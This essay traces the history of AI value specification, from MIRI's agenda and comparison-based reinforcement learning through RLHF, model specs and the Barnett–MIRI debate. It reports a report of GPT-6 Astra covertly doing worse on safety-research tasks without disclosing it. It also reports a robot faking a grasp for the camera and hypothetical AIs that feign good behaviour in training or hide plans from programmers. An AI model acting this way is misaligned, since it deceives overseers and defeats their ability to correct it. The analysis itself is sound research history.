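The person should therefore prefer a clip with 2 more units of reward about 88% of the time. This is the logistic rule from the cake and salad example with *β* fixed at 1. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random. So they used a simple model of human error, although Christiano had argued in 2015 that finding a good one was the main difficulty.

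The method also includes a rough form of ambiguity identification. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They found this approach crude, and on some tasks it did worse than asking about randomly chosen clips.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, where they could check its results against the official score. With 700 human comparisons, it performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the robotics tasks. The games used 5,500 comparisons, and the results varied more. The people giving feedback saw less than 1% of what the systems did and spent between 15 minutes and five hours on each task.

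The backflip was a harder test of the idea, because the task had no official score. One person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, from which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. Christiano and colleagues also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip than the comparisons had.

The comparisons left some problems unsolved. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start instead of throughout training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept one rally going indefinitely. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This was what MIRI had called the problem of environmental goals. The people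 giving feedback wanted the robot to hold the object, but their feedback depended on what they saw.

Taylor and colleagues had warned of a similar limit in 2016. People might one day have to reward a system for its plans to cure cancer, but they can't judge a treatment by reading the plan the way they can judge a backflip by watching it.

### From robots to chatbots

OpenAI's researchers soon applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used comparisons to adjust the style of a model's writing and to train it to summarise articles. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote fluently, but it produced the sexually explicit text that the human judges had rated lowest. Two years earlier, Armstrong and Mindermann had described a theoretical mirror image of a person's values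 that differs from the original by a pair of minus signs.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) got much better summaries with larger models in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. Nisan Stiennon, a mathematician, had written the 2014 note on uncertain utility functions with Fallenstein.

The best-known step was *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward predictor on the rankings and used it to train the model. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year, and other developers adopted the method.

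Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in any broader sense. The contractors also followed written instructions about what to prefer, so someone had to decide what to put in those instructions.

### Writing the values down after all

Developers then made more use of instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a short list of written principles and had it criticise and revise its own answers. A model then used the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons replaced human ones for judging harmfulness.

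The documents have since become much longer. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. It ranks instructions by source, so a developer building a product on the model can override a user, but neither can override OpenAI's basic rules. OpenAI has also trained models to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them before answering.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It mostly explains what the company wants and why, with a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic prefers to develop good judgement in the model because it doesn't think rules can anticipate every situation. It uses the document to produce training material as well as to explain its intentions to the public. Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety, including not undermining human oversight, before its broader ethical judgement when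 the two conflict, because training is imperfect and could give a model mistaken values without anyone noticing. MIRI had made much the same argument to a lawyer in 2016 for putting corrigibility ahead of values.

Two studies from 2025 tested how well models follow such documents. *SpecEval*, by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of intended behaviour. It used each developer's own models to judge whether that developer's models followed its rules, and compliance still differed by up to 20 percentage points between developers.

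In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for cases that model specifications leave undecided. They wrote over 300,000 requests that set two legitimate principles against each other and gave them to 12 leading models. In more than 70,000 cases, the models differed substantially in which value they favoured. On requests where the models disagreed strongly, all five OpenAI models in the study broke OpenAI's specification together 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. Some principles contradicted each other, and others were too vague to decide the case. The three AI models that judged compliance agreed only moderately about what the text required.

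This is a practical form of ambiguity identification. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of many models to find distinctions that the text left undecided, and the developers could then revise it. Most of the tested models are now out of date, so the rates describe the systems of 2025. But a longer document will still have cases that its writers didn't foresee.

### The question that this work answered

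Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form that a machine could use. Developers now write part of their intentions in English and rely on the model to infer the rest. No system could do this in 2014, but models now do it well enough that more than a billion people use the products. This is a useful way to specify a goal when people can check the results.

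It is less of an answer to the problem in the agenda, which was about a superintelligent system that might pursue its goal in ways its operators would never think of. MIRI had noted in 2015 that such a system can't always behave well just by maximising a reward that a much less intelligent supervisor controls. Training on human comparisons has this limitation, and so does training on an AI judge's reading of a constitution if people can't tell whether the judge is right.

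Researchers also dealt differently with each of the four value specification problems that Soares and Fallenstein described. They made practical progress on ambiguity identification. They mostly handled operator modelling by assuming a simple rule for human error, as Christiano and colleagues did. They bypassed multi-level world-models, since a trained network can use the word "diamond" sensibly without anyone knowing where it stores the concept. For normative uncertainty, developers can write a constitution that tells a model to treat moral questions as open, but that does not settle what the model should do about the uncertainty.

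On balance, machine learning researchers replaced MIRI's question with an easier one, which proved far more productive than MIRI's researchers had expected. People still disagree about whether language models have made the original problem easier too. Either way, the outside work is weak evidence that MIRI could safely have left value specification to others, because machine learning researchers took up the parts they could test, and in 2017 those did not include a formal account of what a powerful system should value.

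### Whether MIRI could have done this work

MIRI could probably have produced something like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". The paper had four authors, and its main contributions were a definition and several proofs. MIRI had people with the necessary mathematics, and Armstrong, one of its associates, had already proved results about how value learners behave. Carey's reply to the paper also came from MIRI's circle. This is good evidence that value specification offered work a small group of theorists could do.

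The experiments on comparisons would have been harder for MIRI, but not impossible. Teaching a simulated robot to backflip took less than an hour of one person's attention, but it also required people who were good at making deep reinforcement learning work. MIRI had chosen its researchers mainly for their skill in mathematics. It didn't begin summer trials for software engineers until 2017, and one participant joined the staff. Training large language models was far beyond its budget.

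MIRI's research preferences may have been a bigger obstacle than its staffing. Christiano was willing to build a system that used a crude model of error and worked in a narrow domain, while Taylor and her colleagues wanted guarantees. By MIRI's standards, the backflip experiment solved nothing in principle, because it gave no account of how to recognise human values and the robot's success depended on a person being able to see whether it had done what they wanted.

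## What MIRI researchers and their critics said later

People who worked at MIRI can explain motives that its documents leave out, such as why one problem felt more promising than another. They are less reliable about what they believed before 2017, because language models have since made some old positions look better and others worse, and because MIRI's leaders had publicly argued for a pessimistic view for years. MIRI's critics also had positions to defend, and chose which old passages to quote. A later statement about these years is therefore most credible when a document from the time supports it, or when it is awkward for the person making it.

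### Barnett's argument

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett started the main dispute with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023). He argued that MIRI had presented the specification of human values as a central difficulty, and that language models had shown it to be easier than MIRI thought. His argument depends on separating three things:

- Understanding: a system can model what people value.
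- An explicit value function: people can get a judgement of how good any outcome is, about as accurate as an ordinary person's, in a form that a program can use.
- Pursuit: a system acts to bring about what people value.

Barnett's claim was about the explicit value function. A system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, in which case its understanding would be of no use to anyone else. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave sensible answers to ordinary moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe or show almost any outcome to a model and ask whether the outcome was good. He did not claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

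He took his evidence about MIRI from its own writing and talks. In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe wish has to contain all the judgements the wisher would make. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. The first problem he named was that Mickey's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. He later said that "the critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the result correctly to the part of the system that chooses actions.

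Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only shortly before they matched people at everything else, too late to use that understanding for alignment. Bensinger had already acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

The timing matters because of an argument in one of Bensinger's own essays. He had asked why designers can't simply instruct a system to adopt good values once it is smart enough to know what they are, and answered that someone has to code this instruction at the start, before the system understands the words. If a fairly weak system already understands them, designers can refer to concepts it has.

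### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered in the discussion under Barnett's essay. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that the difficulty was in shaping its preferences. Because human values are complex, designers have to get something complex into those preferences, which he considered harder and more dangerous than getting in something simple. He compared better predictions of human judgement to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need ball bearings, but people had failed to build it for other reasons.

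Soares cited the abstract of his 2015 paper on value learning, where he warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also thought that ordinary moral questions, such as what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, were the wrong test. He considered them easy compared with finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the result stays good however hard a powerful system pursues them. He estimated that the whole task of choosing something worth pursuing made up less than a fifth of the alignment problem.

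When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed testing a model trained only on text from before 1990 by asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the models then in development to invent an idea like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that the test measured the relevant ability only indirectly.

Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. One came from a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky described programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. The AI suggests injecting people with heroin, and the programmers forbid it. After an upgrade, the AI plans to alter people's brains instead. It can now foresee that the programmers would object, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. This AI talks to its programmers in English and knows what they want. Bensinger concluded that the story is about an AI with a bad goal, not one that fails to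 understand people.

He also asked what Barnett's value function would add, since an AI system could already ask a person. Another reply compared it to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system and check every step. Barnett suggested that developers could train a system by having a language model judge the results of its actions, much as OpenAI had trained systems on human preferences. He thought this general approach would more likely than not work for systems at about human level, provided someone also found a way to make a system adopt the goal it was trained on.

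MIRI researchers and their critics disagreed mainly about whether training can give a system the goals its developers want. Bensinger argued that a system's false beliefs get corrected when they conflict with evidence, but its bad preferences do not. Suppose developers want a system to maximise the amount of diamond, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of π. If it realises that they want diamond and that pleasing them will help it calculate digits later, it will make diamond throughout training. Because it behaves exactly as they want, training does not select against its actual goal.

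A critic replied that developers control the training, so they can penalise unwanted behaviour as consistently as they penalise wrong predictions, and in increasingly fine detail. This answers the objection for behaviour that people can recognise as bad, but not for the diamond example, where the system behaves well until it no longer needs its developers.

Later systems have also understood what people wanted without fully complying, though in a less alien way. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause.

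### What the agenda supports

Both sides quote the same passage of the agenda, which Bensinger dates to 2014 and Barnett quotes from a 2017 version. It says that a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" is not enough, because designers must also build it to pursue them. Soares's 2015 abstract makes the same point. MIRI's researchers therefore distinguished understanding values from pursuing them before language models appeared.

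The next lines support Barnett. Their conclusion is that nobody could realistically write out people's intentions for a machine, "even for simple tasks", and they compare learning those intentions to learning to recognise cats. But a cat recogniser only has to classify pictures correctly and needs no motivation. Ambiguity identification also concerns what a set of examples means, not whether a system will act on that meaning.

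Other documents use similar language. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the agenda's question, "How can we formally specify beneficial goals?" In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and her colleagues described value specification as making it easier to state intended goals as objective functions, the scores that a system maximises. Arbital defines the problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent". Bensinger pointed out that this could refer to either the agent's beliefs or its goals.

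The two sides can read the same sentences differently because MIRI's early work assumed a different kind of machine from a trained neural network. Soares and Fallenstein devoted a separate part of their agenda to making an agent reliably pursue a goal. If that part succeeded, the agent would pursue whatever goal its designers gave it, so writing down the right value function and getting the agent to pursue it would be almost the same task. A trained neural network has no obvious place to put such a function, so specifying values and making the system pursue them become separate problems, and solving one may do little to solve the other.

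Barnett is therefore right that MIRI considered an explicit value function an unsolved problem. Bensinger replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever seen such a function as an important part of alignment, but that is hard to reconcile with another Arbital article that Barnett quoted. That article describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. It says that such a function "probably solves the whole problem", and that as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly failed.

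But this function has to do much more than GPT-4 could. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, while the Arbital article's was people's true values in full. The difference matters most when a powerful system searches for outcomes that the function rates highly. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but the function rates it as excellent. A system that considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers a billion will find about a thousand and may prefer them to every good plan.

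Barnett accepted part of this. He expected strange errors if anyone optimised a human-level value function to the extreme, and thought people would still have to learn how to supervise systems more capable than themselves. He hoped that many well-aligned human-level systems would help with that. He also doubted that survival requires perfect values, and quoted a later essay in which Yudkowsky said he used "alignment" to mean something as basic as an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

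On balance, language models made it easier than MIRI's papers implied to get a machine to judge the kinds of outcome that people can judge themselves, which is a large part of value specification, but the models did not provide the function that the agenda needed for a superintelligent system.

The dispute also bears on MIRI's priorities, because if its researchers already thought in 2014 that choosing the right values was a small part of the problem, they had a good reason to give it low priority. Soares's estimate of less than a fifth dates from 2023, but in June 2015 he had called value learning only a fraction of the problem. Taylor's argument from early 2017, in which a planner with its own goal arises inside a system, is even closer to what MIRI said later. But MIRI called a solution to value learning vital in the agenda, and Soares described it as half of the critical work in his 2017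 talk. The later account is probably accurate about the direction of MIRI's thinking, but it makes that thinking sound more settled than it was.

### Starting with a limited task

Yudkowsky had another reason not to hurry. He thought the first very capable system should carry out one limited task, like the strawberry task in his 2017 essay, and then stop. Its designers would need to describe the task, limit side effects and make sure the system accepted correction, but they would not need a full account of human values. People could take their time deciding what they ultimately wanted.

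It is not clear when he first took this view. In 2004 he had proposed that an AI act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, a much broader goal than a limited task. He had changed his mind about what the first systems should do by 2016 at the latest, since he co-wrote the machine learning agenda, which concentrated on limited tasks. His essay on the strawberry followed in February 2017. In his 2017 talk, Soares also recommended starting with "limited-scope goals" instead of trying to solve all of morality first.

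In 2015 Soares discussed a similar idea, a system that cures cancer and then waits for instructions, but he treated it as a case in which value learning might be easier, not as MIRI's plan. The limited-task view therefore helps explain why operator modelling and normative uncertainty were missing from the 2016 agenda, and why MIRI could leave value specification alone after 2017. It explains 2014 and 2015 less well, unless Yudkowsky already held the view and had not yet published it.

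MIRI's public writing may have misled readers about its priorities. Soares explained in 2023 that he usually began by discussing the fragility of human values, because most audiences think of that problem first. He would then suggest having the machine work out what people want, and only then recommend giving it a minimal task. Someone who heard only the beginning would reasonably conclude that MIRI was mainly trying to describe human values.

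Even a limited task has to be specified. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. One more bucket might raise this to 99.95%, which adds 0.0005 to its expected score. The goal has no penalty for flooding the room, so the broom fetches the bucket. According to Bensinger, such examples are meant to show that it is hard to define any ranking of outcomes that a system could maximise to finish even a small task without serious harm.

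One reader objected that developers were already getting AI systems to do small, harmless tasks through ordinary training. He expected MIRI to answer that this would stop working once systems could make plans that people can't supervise. If that is MIRI's view, evidence from current systems can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same results until then.

Yudkowsky did not think language models had made limited tasks much safer. He wrote that designers should aim for concepts such as corrigibility, low impact and soft (or mild) optimisation, but that people don't have these values, so the training data does not contain them. Another reader replied that people write about these ideas at length, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". The reply seems right about the concepts, since a model can learn them from text even if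 nobody has these values. Whether a model would act on them under pressure is again a question about what it pursues rather than what it understands.

### How the researchers looked back

Taylor's 2017 statement is still the most useful account by someone who did the research, because she wrote it soon after she stopped. She blamed the difficulty of stating the problems and her own preference for theory. Soares and Bensinger later explained what MIRI had argued, but not why a year of work produced so little.

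Bensinger wrote that it was no coincidence that MIRI had worked on making advanced AI understandable instead of on language or machine ethics. He thought the main problem was aiming a superintelligence at any goal at all. This matches the order of the agenda, in which the theory of reliable agents comes first.

He also conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about *inner alignment*, which means getting a trained system to adopt the goal its designers train it on. MIRI's introduction to corrigibility had not stressed inner alignment, because the corrigibility problem could be illustrated without it. The admission is credible because it is awkward for MIRI. It implies that carelessness alone does not explain why some readers thought the main problem was to write down the right goal.

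Soares said that he had not chosen the name "value learning" and probably would not have used it for his problem if others hadn't already done so. He thought the problem was not "all that hard" if one assumed that a machine can be directed to work out what people want. The remaining difficulty was directing the machine correctly, and he did not say how to do that. Eight years after writing MIRI's main paper on value learning, he was optimistic about the general approach but still had no formulation of it.

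Another participant, who had written about the same problem, thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had held roughly consistent views since 2016 but had never explained them clearly. He found the central idea very difficult to put into words and considered his own best attempt mediocre. He thought most of the published arguments packed too much into imperfect analogies. This supports the explanation that no one had formulated the problem. If people who agreed with MIRI couldn't state the problem to each other's satisfaction, a new recruit would have struggled to start work on it.

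A year later, Barnett regretted his essay's careless wording but not its argument. He restated it as a claim that people interested in AI safety around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually act on what their users mean. One reviewer thought that nearly everyone, including MIRI, had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023 about whether people could safely extract approximate human values from a machine. He was struck by how defensive the replies were, and suspected that middle-aged people find it hard to notice such changes in themselves. Another suggested that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008.

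### MIRI's turn to policy

In 2024 MIRI began prioritizing policy and public communication over research. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive since 2023, said that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would instead try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. The release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger than MIRI had expected. In autumn 2023, a poll of most of MIRI's researchers had given a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence.

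Bourgon also wrote that, after the years of agent foundations research, MIRI put most of its effort from 2017 to 2020 into new research that involved more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

The new research began just as work on the machine learning agenda was ending. MIRI had judged that agenda less tractable than its other projects, but its leaders later gave up on the main alternative too. The failure on value specification may therefore have been less unusual than it looks from the progress ratings for 2015 and 2016.

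MIRI's turn to policy is weak evidence about value specification in particular, because the reasoning behind it applied to every part of the agenda. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment with their present abilities, and should first make themselves more intelligent, for example by running human minds on computers. One staff member disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI could do best and that it should do more experiments.

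By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had taken their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that current training methods produce systems with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that these drives look harmless in training but lead to catastrophe when the systems become more powerful or meet unfamiliar situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He thought the concern had real force but was less worried than Yudkowsky. If the argument is right, even a complete and correct account of human values would not make such a system safe, because developers could not reliably train the system to have those values.
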